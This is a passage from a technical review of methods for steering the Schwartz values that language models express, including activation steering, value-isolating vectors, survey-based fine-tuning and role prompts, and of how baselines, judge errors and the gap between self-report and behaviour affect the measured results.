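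The corrected vectors did 4.5 points better than the uncorrected ones on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The prompt did at least as well as the corrected vectors for every combination.

The correction made steering worse when the requested values had similar vectors. The vector for technology and economics has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the one for future generations, while the other two pairs have similarities of 0.54 and 0.55. A further test with social justice and future generations, whose vectors have a similarity of 0.87, gave a net effect of 15.5 points without the correction and 3.5 with it. When a person wants two values whose vectors point in mostly the same direction, the shared part is useful, and separating the vectors removes much of it. Pan and colleagues propose weakening the correction in such cases but haven't tested this on generated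 answers.

Every combination also gave equal weight to the requested values, so the experiment doesn't show that asking for 0.7 of one value and 0.3 of another produces a different answer from asking for 0.5 of each. Being able to make such distinctions is the main theoretical advantage of numerical weights over a prompt, and the job-seeker's request depends on it. Pan and colleagues say they don't claim that nearby weights lead to distinguishable answers.

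Other researchers have tried to improve the prompt instead. *PICACO* (2025) searches for a single instruction that balances several values, using a statistical measure of how strongly a group of variables depend on each other. Pan and colleagues report that it handles up to eight values, but a written instruction has no natural way to express exact weights for each value.

### Isolating each value in the training texts

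Mittal and colleagues tackle overlap at an earlier stage, by changing the texts that the steering vectors come from. They want models to follow an organisation's values, such as integrity, confidentiality and innovation. They use PROTECT, a collection of workplace scenarios, each labelled with the relevant values from a list of 21. A good answer must comply with all the relevant values, so the task differs from matching a profile, in which some values should have more weight than others.

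The simplest way to get a vector for confidentiality is to collect scenarios that involve it and compare answers that comply with all the relevant values to answers that violate them all. But if a scenario also involves integrity, the same pair of answers contributes to both vectors. The resulting 21 vectors were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity between 0.91 and 0.94 in the three models tested. They mostly captured the general difference between complying and not complying.

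Value-isolating activation steering (VIAS) uses two prompts for the same scenario. One lists all the relevant values and the other leaves out the target value. If a scenario involves confidentiality, integrity and innovation, and the target is confidentiality, the second prompt lists only integrity and innovation. A judge model keeps the pair of answers only if the first complies with confidentiality and the second doesn't. Both must also comply with at least half of the other relevant values. The vector for confidentiality is the average difference in hidden states between the two kinds of answer.

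Leaving out a value usually didn't change whether the model complied with it. Of roughly 2,965 candidate pairs per model, only 384 passed the checks for Qwen2.5-7B, 753 for Phi-3.5-mini and 803 for Mistral-7B. The pairs also don't fully isolate the omitted value, because the rule about the other values is loose. In a scenario with four other values, one answer could comply with all four and the other with only two.

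The new vectors overlapped much less. Their average absolute cosine similarity fell to 0.09 for Qwen and 0.10 for Mistral, but only to 0.45 for Phi.

Mittal and colleagues then combine the vectors in two ways. The raw version averages the differences from all the pairs, so values with more pairs have more influence. The weighted version starts with the value that has the most pairs and removes from each later vector whatever it shares with the earlier ones. A vector with a similarity of 0.6 to the first would keep 80% of its length. The order matters because the first vector keeps everything it shares with the others. The weighted version then gives less weight to noisy vectors and to those with little left after the removal. Both versions produce one vector and apply it to every scenario, whereas the correction that Pan and colleagues use takes the request as input.

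The table shows how often each method complied with every relevant value in 800 test scenarios. "Value prompt" means a prompt that lists the relevant values. The steering results are for the raw version.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 63.8% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| Value prompt | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
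| Overlapping vectors | 60.4% | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| VIAS | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Overlapping vectors and value prompt | 67.0% | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| VIAS and value prompt | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

VIAS with the prompt had the highest rate of these methods on all three models. Its advantage over the prompt alone was not statistically significant for Qwen (p = 0.108) or Mistral (p = 0.054). The gain for Phi was much larger, at 12.1 points, but it depended on which layer the researchers steered. They couldn't explain why Phi benefited more. The judge that scored the answers had also selected the training pairs, which could favour VIAS, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators.

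On Qwen, adding VIAS to the prompt left the share of individual values satisfied at 89.4% but raised the share of scenarios with every value satisfied by 2.2 percentage points. The model missed about as many values as before, but in fewer scenarios. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether missing one value makes the whole answer unacceptable.

The comparison with fine-tuning is less favourable to VIAS than the table suggests. Mittal and colleagues trained each model on its own answers that the judge had marked as complying with every relevant value. Without a prompt, fine-tuning did better than VIAS on Qwen and worse on Mistral and Phi. They never combined fine-tuning with the value prompt, so fine-tuning alone can't be compared fairly with VIAS plus the prompt. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment, adding a prompt to LoRA raised its rank correlation from 0.377 to 0.522. Mittal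 and colleagues also fine-tuned each model only once and used somewhat different test settings for the fine-tuned models.

The lower overlap didn't give independent control over each value. If it had, a vector made only from the values relevant to a scenario should have worked better than one made from all 21. For the weighted version of VIAS, using only the relevant values improved the result on Mistral by 2.0 points but lowered it on Qwen and Phi. In another test, the researchers steered towards one value at a time and divided the average change in that value by the average size of the changes in the others. A ratio above 1 would mean the target improved by more than the other values moved. The ratios were 0.45 for Phi, −0.14 for Mistral and −0.53 for Qwen, so on Mistral and Qwen, steering towards a value lowered compliance with it on average.

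## Differences in precision between values

Averages over all ten values hide large differences between them. For example, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that ConVA, their form of activation steering, succeeds less often for power than for other values, and that rival methods are similarly uneven. Yet in a later experiment with assigned roles, power moved further than any other value. Both results can be right, because a value can move far and still miss its target, and either measure can depend mostly on the baseline.

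### How the baseline limits a gain

If a model favours benevolence in 90% of its answers and power in 10%, steering can raise benevolence by at most 10 percentage points, but power by up to 90. The table shows what happens if a method changes half of the answers that don't yet favour the target value into ones that do.

| | Benevolence | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 10% |
| After steering | 95% | 55% |
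| Gain | 5 points | 45 points |
| Relative improvement | 5.6% | 450% |
| Share of the possible gain | 50% | 50% |
| Distance from a target of 95% | 0 points | 40 points |
| Distance from a target of 60% | 35 points | 5 points |

Power moves nine times as far as the other value, but both move by the same share of the distance available to them. Which value ends up closer to its target depends on the target. When the aim is to lower the values, power has less room to move than the other value and can fall by only 10 points.

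Dividing each change by the largest change possible makes the comparison fairer, but the result becomes unreliable near the ends of the scale. If 98 of 100 answers already reflect a value, a single changed answer counts as half of the possible gain.

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling et al., 2024) had already separated a model's baseline from how far prompts can shift it, though for personas in general rather than Schwartz's values. Its steerability indices estimate this shift in each direction along a dimension. The paper found that many models of that time were limited in how far they could be steered, because their baselines were skewed and they moved more easily in one direction than the other.

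### Steering ten values through conflicts

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide enough detail in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* to examine both effects value by value. They took 12 pairs of opposed values and wrote three scenarios for each pair, set in public, professional and personal life. In one, which sets achievement against benevolence, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse and would lose the record by stopping to help. GPT-4o then wrote five versions of each scenario.

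Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first said what the people in the scenario should do. They then gave advice as someone who favours one of the two values, and again as someone who favours the other. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer resembled that of a person guided by the value. Its ratings correlated with those of three human annotators at 0.75, about as well as the annotators' ratings did with each other (0.76).

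The table shows the paper's model-level scores averaged over the ten models. Zero is a model's average rating over all its answers and both values in each conflict.

| Value | Baseline | Supporting role | Opposing role | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1.30 | 1.85 | −0.33 | 0.55 | 1.63 |
| Stimulation | −0.56 | 1.44 | −1.16 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| Hedonism | −1.41 | 0.72 | −1.79 | 2.13 | 0.38 |
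| Achievement | −0.66 | 1.40 | −1.05 | 2.06 | 0.39 |
| Power | −1.69 | 1.34 | −1.86 | 3.03 | 0.17 |
| Security | 1.85 | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| Conformity | 0.86 | 1.72 | −0.94 | 0.87 | 1.80 |
| Tradition | 0.80 | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| Benevolence | 2.07 | 2.29 | −0.59 | 0.22 | 2.66 |
| Universalism | 1.90 | 1.97 | −0.82 | 0.08 | 2.72 |

The supporting role gave the highest score and the opposing role the lowest in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. Universalism accounts for four of the seven exceptions, which isn't surprising because its scores had little room to rise. No model scored above 2.42 for any value in any role.

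Power rose the most, by 3.03 points, but still finished lower than every other value except hedonism. This counts as a success if the goal is to move a model towards power, but not if it is to match the level that security reaches.

Across the ten values, the correlation between baseline and rise is −0.98. This is partly arithmetic, since the rise is the final score minus the baseline. But the final scores also span a narrower range than the baselines (0.72 to 2.30, compared with −1.69 to 2.07), so the baseline largely determines the rise. For each additional point in the baseline, the rise is about 0.7 points smaller, and so the final score is about 0.3 points higher.

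The baseline explains decreases less well, with a correlation of 0.85. Security is the clearest exception. Its baseline was almost the same as universalism's, but the opposing role lowered security by 1.13 points and universalism by 2.72. Models seem to keep some concern for safety even when their role gives them a reason to prioritize something else.

These comparisons are limited because the ten rows aren't independent. When a model plays a strategist who wants power, the same answer counts as support for power and as opposition to universalism. Security's resistance to steering could therefore come partly from its being paired with self-direction and stimulation, since a person can often pursue those values and still take precautions. GPT-4o also rated only the two values in each conflict, so the experiment didn't measure changes in the other eight.

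The averages also hide large differences between models. With the supporting role, the score for power reached 2.42 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only −0.42 in GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored low on hedonism, stimulation and achievement in the same test, so it may play self-interested roles more cautiously in general.

### Why a value can come first and still resist criticism

A more forceful prompt removed the differences in rank. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone whose "entire worldview, logic, and decision-making" followed one supreme principle, then named and defined the target value. The target ranked first in all 20 combinations of model and value. Power had started ninth and hedonism tenth in GPT-5.2, and the order was reversed in Qwen3-Max.

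Two of the 20 successes required no change in rank, because security was already first in GPT-5.2 and universalism in Qwen3-Max. The prompt also asked for an extreme, and first place doesn't show how far ahead the target value was or whether a model could put it second on request. The middle of the ranking may be less reliable than the top, since stimulation was fifth in Qwen3-Max's baseline in this test but seventh based on its scores in the role experiment.

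The models were less accommodating when evaluating a value than when acting on it. Zhang and colleagues told the models that some critics think prioritising the value can hinder social progress or cause harm, and asked them to analyse the criticism and discuss the value's downsides. GPT-4o rated each answer's attitude from −2 (strong rejection) to +2 (strong defence).

The average ratings for stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition were negative in all ten models. Ratings for self-direction and universalism were zero or higher in every model, and averaged +0.57 and +0.79. Ratings for security and benevolence were zero or higher in only five of the ten, and averaged +0.03 and +0.24.

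These results are compatible with the 20 successes because the two tests used different prompts and scored the answers differently. A model can write as a person devoted to power and, when asked for an assessment, still list the harms of putting power first. One test only required the target value to rank above nine others, while the other measured whether the text defended or criticised the value. No prompt told the models to reject universalism as a supreme principle, so the successes don't show that every value can be lowered at will.

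The ratings also don't justify a word as strong as "protected." GPT-4o was instructed to give +1 to an answer that acknowledges some risks but affirms the value overall, so a balanced essay on the downsides of universalism could score above zero. Even when the prompt invited praise, answers about power and conformity averaged slightly below zero (−0.06 and −0.11).

Whether a value holds up depends on the kind of pressure it faces. Universalism had the best average under criticism, but it fell furthest when models took a role that opposed it, ending below the model's overall average in seven of ten models. Security barely held up under criticism, but it stayed above that average in nine models when the role opposed it.

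### Baselines that depend on the situation

If the baseline explains much of the movement, how researchers measure the baseline matters. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' answers to the 40-item PVQ with their answers to the neutral conflict scenarios. From the questionnaire to the scenarios, tradition rose relative to the other values in all ten models, by 0.78 points on average, and benevolence by 0.64. Self-direction rose by 0.65, while conformity fell by 0.99, universalism by 0.53 and power by 0.38.

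Having to make a choice may not be the only cause of the difference. In the questionnaire, each model's task was to compare a portrait with its own behavioural guidelines, whereas in the scenarios the task was to judge what other people should do. Whatever the cause, someone who used the PVQ to decide how much to raise conformity would start from a score that is too high for advice about dilemmas.

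The profile changed again in another version of the test, where an emergency message warned that any delay would cause "total systemic failure" and forced the model to choose one value over the other. Security rose in all ten models, by an average of 0.58 points, with increases ranging from 0.07 in GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.29 in Qwen3-Max. Achievement rose by 0.39 and conformity by 0.33. Tradition, hedonism and stimulation fell by 0.54, 0.47 and 0.32.

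A warning of collapse is itself a reason to care about security, so some of this shift may be a response to the message's content. On Qwen3-Max, however, a milder message that mentioned limited time but no catastrophe produced a similar pattern of changes (correlation 0.74). If the job-seeker has to reply to the agency by tonight, a model with the same steering may therefore emphasize security more than it did in a test without a deadline.

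### How the values fared with other methods

The next table collects results from earlier experiments. The models, judges and scores differ, so the table can't be used to rank the values. Even within the column for Kim and colleagues, the sizes of the shifts can't be compared between values, because each value has its own scale.

The ConVA threshold is the target confidence that the value is present, which Jin and colleagues set for Llama-2-7b-chat. The CAA strength is the multiplier Yang and colleagues used for contrastive activation addition on LLaMA-3-8B. NeVA is Yang and colleagues' method of editing selected neurons. A dash means the researchers don't single out the value.

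| Value | ConVA threshold | CAA strength | Results with ConVA and NeVA | Response to prompts in Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.95 | 0.30 | Especially large gain with NeVA | – |
| Stimulation | 0.93 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Hedonism | 0.90 | 0.05 | – | Rises reliably, resists lowering |
| Achievement | 0.97 | 0.20 | Success rate of 6% unsteered, 28% with ConVA, 52% with NeVA | – |
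| Power | 0.92 | 0.30 | Lower success with ConVA; limited or negligible gain in a second test | – |
| Security | 0.975 | 0.20 | – | Mostly falls, because it starts high |
| Conformity | 0.88 | 0.11 | Limited or negligible gain with ConVA | Hardly moves in either direction |
| Tradition | 0.92 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Benevolence | 0.91 | 0.08 | Especially large gain with NeVA | Hardly falls in Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, falls substantially in the most steerable models |
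| Universalism | 0.94 | 0.215 | Especially large gain with NeVA | Hardly falls in Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, falls substantially in the most steerable models |

Control over conformity is the most consistently weak. Besides the two results in the table, Abbo and Belpaeme closed only 18% of the gap to a perfect score when they named conformity in a prompt. The roles in the conflict experiment had a larger effect, raising conformity by 0.87 points and lowering it by 1.80. One difference is that a role comes with a concrete aim, such as defending a particular rule, which makes it clearer what conformity requires than the word alone does.

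### Testing the explanations

A skewed baseline accounts for most of the rises in the conflict experiment and for Kim and colleagues' finding that security mainly falls. It can also explain why a value with a low baseline has a low success rate after steering. But it doesn't explain why ConVA produced so little gain for power in the test by Yang and colleagues, since power's low baseline left it plenty of room to rise.

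Safety training could be responsible, since it rewards considerate answers and might make models less likely to favour power. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Under criticism, the rating for power fell from −0.67 to −1.35 after tuning, while that for universalism rose from +0.15 to +0.58. Urgency raised the rating for power by 2.97 points in the raw model but by only 0.77 in the tuned one.

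This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and instruction tuning involves much more than safety. The raw model already responded to supporting and opposing roles in the expected order, so tuning seems to have adjusted the response to context rather than created it.

Benevolence and universalism fell further than any other values under the opposing roles, which suggests that safety training does not simply lock them in place. When Kim and colleagues told models to reject one of these values outright, it hardly changed in Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet but fell substantially in the most steerable models, such as Grok-4. A role such as a strategist seeking control over water supplies instead lowers universalism by giving the model another goal to pursue. In some models, training may therefore protect these values more against outright rejection than against competing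 priorities.

Alternatively, some models may represent certain values poorly. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge about a value could limit control over it. When they used only 80% of the training texts on Qwen2.5-14B, steering towards hedonism and stimulation worked as well as with the full set, but success for achievement and power fell by about 13% to 40%. The vectors for achievement and power apparently need more examples to be reliable.

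Jin and colleagues also looked at which words the vectors favour in Llama-3-8B. The hedonism vector favours "indulge", "treats" and "gourmet". The power vector favours "politician", but also "however", "lifetime" and a programming term. This is weak evidence because the words come from the model's last layer, and ConVA does not steer the last five layers.

NeVA uses the same training texts as ConVA, yet it had the highest success rate on every value, including power. The models must therefore represent power well enough to be steered towards it, so ConVA's difficulty with power is at least partly a limitation of the method.

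Tuning separate settings for each value can also create differences. ConVA's threshold is 0.92 for power and 0.97 for achievement. These thresholds contribute 2.44 and 3.48 to the formula for the size of its shift, so with the same probe and starting point, ConVA would make a smaller shift towards power than towards achievement. But the thresholds for hedonism and conformity are even lower, and Jin and colleagues don't report the same problem for those values.

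Yang and colleagues used almost the same ConVA thresholds on three other models, so their result for power may reflect settings that suited Llama-2-7b-chat better than the models they tested. For contrastive activation addition, they set the strength almost four times as high for power as for benevolence. NeVA's settings varied much less across values. On LLaMA-3-8B, it edited 3% of the neurons for every value, with a strength of 1.0 for hedonism and 0.9 for the others. Such similar settings make a comparison between values easier to interpret, but even equal settings don't guarantee an equally large change inside the model.

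Baseline skew has the strongest numerical support of the four explanations, but that support mainly concerns how far values rise. The evidence about training and the evidence about representation each come from one or two models. To separate these causes, an experiment would need to steer all ten values in the same model, with several settings for each, and report the baseline, the result and the distance from a specified target.

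### Choosing an intervention for each value

If values respond differently, there is little reason to use the same method for all of them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes choosing the least resource-intensive intervention that works for each value. An experimenter could first check whether the unsteered model already meets the target, then try a prompt, and move on to activation steering or fine-tuning only if the prompt fails.

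Several results above support this idea. GPT-5.2 already puts security first without steering, so a request that only asks for security to rank first may need no intervention. Kim and colleagues lowered conformity much further by naming its two components in the prompt, but the same change hardly helped with benevolence. A better prompt may therefore be enough for some values but not others. Activation steering also required more training texts for the power and achievement vectors than for the hedonism and stimulation vectors.

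The method also has to be chosen separately for each model. Assigning a role was enough to bring the value of power close to the top of the scale in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not in GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing every combination of value, method and model takes time and computation, which could cancel out the savings unless many people use the resulting system.

Deciding what counts as sufficient is harder. The job-seeker wants security first and achievement second, and GPT-5.2 ranks achievement seventh by default. The supreme-principle prompt would lift achievement to first place, above security. It takes little effort and fully succeeds at raising a single value, but it overshoots this person's profile. A weaker prompt might put achievement second, or it might also raise power, which has a target of −0.2. An experimenter therefore has to set a tolerance for the whole profile before comparing how much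 effort the interventions take, and then test the chosen ones together, because a method that is sufficient for one value can move the others out of range.

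## Whether control scores reflect behaviour

An experimenter who steers a model towards security can score at least four things: how the model rates itself on a questionnaire, how strongly its text expresses security, which option it picks in a scenario, and what it does over a whole conversation. Studies differ in which they measure. Kovač and colleagues scored PVQ answers, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a judge rate how strongly a text reflects each value, and the control success rate counts answers that lean towards an action. Few tests cover more than one answer.

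A model can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Suppose the job-seeker's model gives a 6 to every PVQ item on security. Its advice might still leave out the permanent contract, or praise the contract for two paragraphs and then recommend the start-up. A model that recommends the agency at first might switch as soon as the job-seeker mentions that the start-up has offered a better job title.

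### From survey answers to verdicts

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained models on survey ratings alone and then looked for changes in other tasks. The first version of their paper, *Survey-to-Behavior*, covered 20 values. The figures here come from the current version, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, which uses Schwartz's ten values.

The researchers turned 594 statements about values into 16,000 survey questions, each asking the model to rate from 1 to 6 how much a statement motivates its actions. To lower a value, they trained the model to answer 1 to every question about it and to keep its usual answers for the other nine values. Judged by the questionnaire alone, this control was precise. On new statements, ratings for the target value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points in the three models, while ratings for the other values moved by 0.18 to 0.56 points on average.

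The second test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just paid off their debts refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. GPT-4o labelled the value at stake (here, security) and the verdicts to expect from people who care about it a lot or a little. The score is

gain = Δp(low) − Δp(high) + 0.5·Δp(other)

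where Δp is the change in a verdict's probability, "low" and "high" are the verdicts expected from people who care little or a lot about the value, and "other" is the remaining verdict. The comparison is with a model trained on the same questions without any change to its ratings. Moving 10 points of probability from the high verdict to the low one gives a gain of 20 points, so even a fairly large gain can leave the most likely verdict unchanged.

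| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |

For five of the seven values, the change in survey ratings carried over to verdicts in every model. Conformity did not, although its survey ratings fell as intended. The researchers traced this to the survey's wording. About three quarters of the conformity statements contained words of restraint such as "follow" or "obey", and only a fifth contained words of action such as "choose" or "support". When GPT-4o rewrote them in more active terms, the gains became positive in all three models (2.0 to 3.6 points). Rewriting statements about other values in less active terms reduced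 their gains, and for universalism on Qwen the gain fell from 14.6 to −11.8. Training a model to give a value the same low rating can therefore shift its verdicts in opposite directions, depending on how the survey describes the value.

The evidence is weaker for raising a value, which is what the job-seeker needs for security. Training the models to answer 6 moved verdicts in the intended direction by only 0.6 to 3.6 points on average, partly because most ratings were already high. When DPO and activation steering used the same statements to lower values, the average shift in the intended direction was never more than 1.2 points.

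Some of the effect also carried over to a longer task, the MACHIAVELLI text adventure games, which award points for achieving goals and record harmful or power-seeking acts. Lowering achievement reduced the game score in all three models, but lowering power had no consistent effect, and LLaMA's power-seeking score rose by 5.5 points. The survey statements about power mostly concern legitimate authority, wealth and reputation, which differ somewhat from the power-seeking acts the games record.

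### Comparing models' behaviour with people's

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tested whether values induced by a prompt are associated with the same behaviours in models as in people. They told seven models to imagine being a person who "greatly values" one of the ten values, then gave them the 40-item PVQ and, separately, five behavioural tests. To imitate a population, they mixed the answers in proportion to how often each value dominates in people, and used the unprompted model's answers for the 53% with no dominant value.

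They then made a table for each model of the correlations between every value and every behaviour, and correlated each table with a matching one from studies of people. A score of 1 would mean that the model's pattern matches the human one exactly.

| Test of behaviour | Average match over seven models |
|---|---|
| Game that trades one's own gain against giving to charity | 0.78 |
| Frequency of everyday behaviours | 0.73 |
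| Big Five personality questionnaire | 0.64 |
| Likelihood of donating to various causes | 0.45 |
| Helping and sharing | 0.39 |

The prompt evidently affects more than answers about values. But in four of the five tests, the model only describes what it does or would do, so these tests are more like questionnaires than observations of behaviour. The charity game is the closest to a real choice, and its high match is the best evidence here that values carry over to behaviour. As with the maps of the value circle, the score does not reflect the size of the effects.

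In a further test, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description of a value with a PVQ already filled in by a model that had received the value prompt. The average match fell from 0.59 to 0.42, and for three of the seven models it was below 0.2. For those three, a completed PVQ was a poor guide to how a person with those answers would behave. GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly higher with the completed questionnaire (0.68) than with the description (0.66).

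### Self-report without the behaviour

Questionnaire answers can be very consistent and still predict behaviour poorly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits particular to language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The items formed five traits, each with an alpha of at least .93, far higher than the PVQ's with people. Then 151 people rated a sample of the models' open-ended answers on the same traits.

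The models' self-descriptions correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09 on average. Poor ratings can't explain this, because people and judge models agreed with each other at 0.51. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, yet its correlation with self-report was −0.14. Wordiness did somewhat better, at 0.40. These are traits rather than values, and nobody steered the models, but a study that steers a model and reports only its PVQ scores also relies on self-reports reflecting behaviour.

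Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested the link between what models report about themselves and how they behave under steering. They added the same steering vector, at the same strength, while a model answered questionnaires about itself and while it played two games of chance. In one game, each card turned over adds to the winnings but may bring a loss, and in the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. They built the vectors from four kinds of material, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

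The table shows the median effects as multiples of the typical variation among random vectors. An effect had to exceed roughly 3.5 to count.

| What the vector came from | Effect in the games | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
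| Big Five personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the two kinds of trait description had a clear effect in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and in none of the 40 game tests. Increasing the strength didn't help. Vectors from the model's own choices changed its play but hardly changed its self-description. Only 7% of their effect remained when the researchers tried them on the other game, so they didn't capture a general preference for risk.

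Task instructions seemed to affect both, but one instruction told the model to flip "as many cards as possible", so the vector may have captured little more than a preference for large numbers. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of the vector associated with quantities and other surface features, only 32% of the effect on play remained.

Combining a steering vector that increases risky play with one that lowers self-reported risk-taking, or the reverse, moved models' reports and actions in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. When risky play rose and self-reported risk-taking fell, anyone relying on the questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the model had become more careful.

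It isn't known whether vectors for Schwartz's values have the same weakness. The study covers a single trait, and each game test records one decision. ConVA's vectors also came from texts describing attitudes, and Jin and colleagues used them to change which actions models recommended. But recommending that a fictional Sarah spend her bonus is still producing text about someone else's decision, whereas in the games the model made the decision itself.

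### Concrete choices that move while abstract judgements stay put

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a different mismatch. They trained probes on abstract descriptions of ten values, including equality, curiosity and courage, and used the probes' directions to steer six models. The models judged whether abstract descriptions and stories about concrete events were relevant to a value, and chose between two actions. Steering changed their judgements about events and their choices of action, but not their judgements about abstract descriptions.

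The researchers prefer the explanation that abstract values act as stable anchors inside the model. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract texts. They had removed the events and choices on which a model was nearly certain, but the abstract texts remained sharply divided between "relevant" and "irrelevant".

The same steering effect can look large or negligible depending on the model's starting probabilities. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of answering "relevant", where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the model's probability of answering "relevant" starts at 50% for a text, it rises to 73%. If it starts at 99% for half the texts in a set and 1% for the other half, the average rises only from 50% to 51%.

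So the result doesn't establish that abstract values resist steering, though it does mean that a test with only abstract statements could miss a real change in decisions. It also isn't the reverse of the finding about risk, because judging whether a text concerns equality differs from reporting how much one values equality. Selecting undecided cases also limits the positive result. If a model is already 99% likely to recommend the start-up, a vector that works well on close calls may not change its advice to the job-seeker.

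### Values in conversation

A conversation gives a model more chances to lose its assigned values, and Kim and colleagues found that steered answers drifted towards neutral over 100 questions. But *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) found that agents often didn't express their assigned values even at the start.

Researchers created 1,238 agents based on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each had a demographic description, a communication style and a position on two dimensions: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival (broadly, security) versus self-expression. The agents held nearly 4,000 conversations on topics such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age, and kept a summary of earlier ones. A judge model then inferred each agent's values from what it had said.

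An agent counted as faithful if its first two conversations fitted its assigned values. The strict rule required it to lean clearly towards the assigned side, while the lenient rule also accepted a balanced position. An agent counted as having drifted if its position over all its conversations differed from its position in the first two.

| Model | Faithful, strict | Faithful, lenient | Drift, strict | Faithful without demographics, strict |
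|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 39.0% |

The low drift does not show success, since an agent that ignores its assigned values from the first message and never changes also has no drift. Measuring only stability would not have revealed the failure.

Removing the demographic details seems to have helped GPT-4o and Gemini a lot, perhaps because the models draw assumptions from those details that compete with the assigned values. But that test used only 82 agents, chosen to cover every combination of values evenly, whereas the mix of values in the full set followed the survey. Some of the improvement could come from this difference, especially as moderate profiles were hard to maintain.

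Agents told to be persuasive had three to five times the odds of being unfaithful compared with agents given the comparison style. Atif and colleagues assigned styles at random, so this is better evidence of a cause than the associations with demographics. They suggest that the instruction to persuade competes with the instruction to hold certain values. If so, asking the job-seeker's model to argue forcefully could make it follow its value profile less closely.

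The percentages are approximate, as Atif and colleagues acknowledge. A discussion of water limits may give agents few chances to express a view on tradition, which would leave the judge with little evidence. Some agents may therefore have had the target values without showing them.

### When the judge mistakes one value for its neighbour

Except for questionnaires and fixed choices, nearly all these scores depend on a judge that can recognise values in text. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each basic value. Twenty models picked the correct main value for 68% of the texts and had it among their top three for 89%. Of their mistakes, 50.9% fell on a value next to the correct one. The share would have been 24.4% if the models had followed their general preferences among the labels.

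Many of the confusions run mainly one way:

| Correct value | Value the models picked | How often | Reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Such mistakes can make leakage appear where there was none. Suppose steering turns 40 out of 100 answers from achievement to universalism and changes nothing else. A judge with these average error rates recognises universalism in 47.5% of cases, so it labels 19 of the 40 correctly and another 12 as benevolence. The experimenter would report less than half of the real gain and a leakage of 12 points into benevolence. If steering towards benevolence also changed 40 answers, the judge would recognise about 33 of them, and the normalised leakage ratio would be 12/33, or 0.36, with no actual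 leakage.

In the job-seeker's case, a judge could count advice to follow office rules as support for security, which would make the answer look closer to the target than it is. Models also mistook security for power about four times as often as expected, typically when a text described someone taking control to protect others, so good advice about security might appear to exceed the limit on power.

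Judge models differ in how often they mislabel the value a text expresses. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate model, made most types of mistake much less often. Two experimenters using different judges could therefore report different spillover for identical answers.

The test was harder than most judging in one way, because the models had to choose a single label without seeing definitions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's judge had a definition of every value and rated each one separately, which may reduce confusion. But Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts on which two other models had already agreed, so ordinary answers are probably less clear-cut. Some of the confusion also comes from the texts themselves, since two people labelling the same text chose the same value only 62% of the time. However, the main confusions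 remained in the texts where both people confirmed the label.

### What low agreement does to small differences

Raw agreement between two people can look high merely because one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

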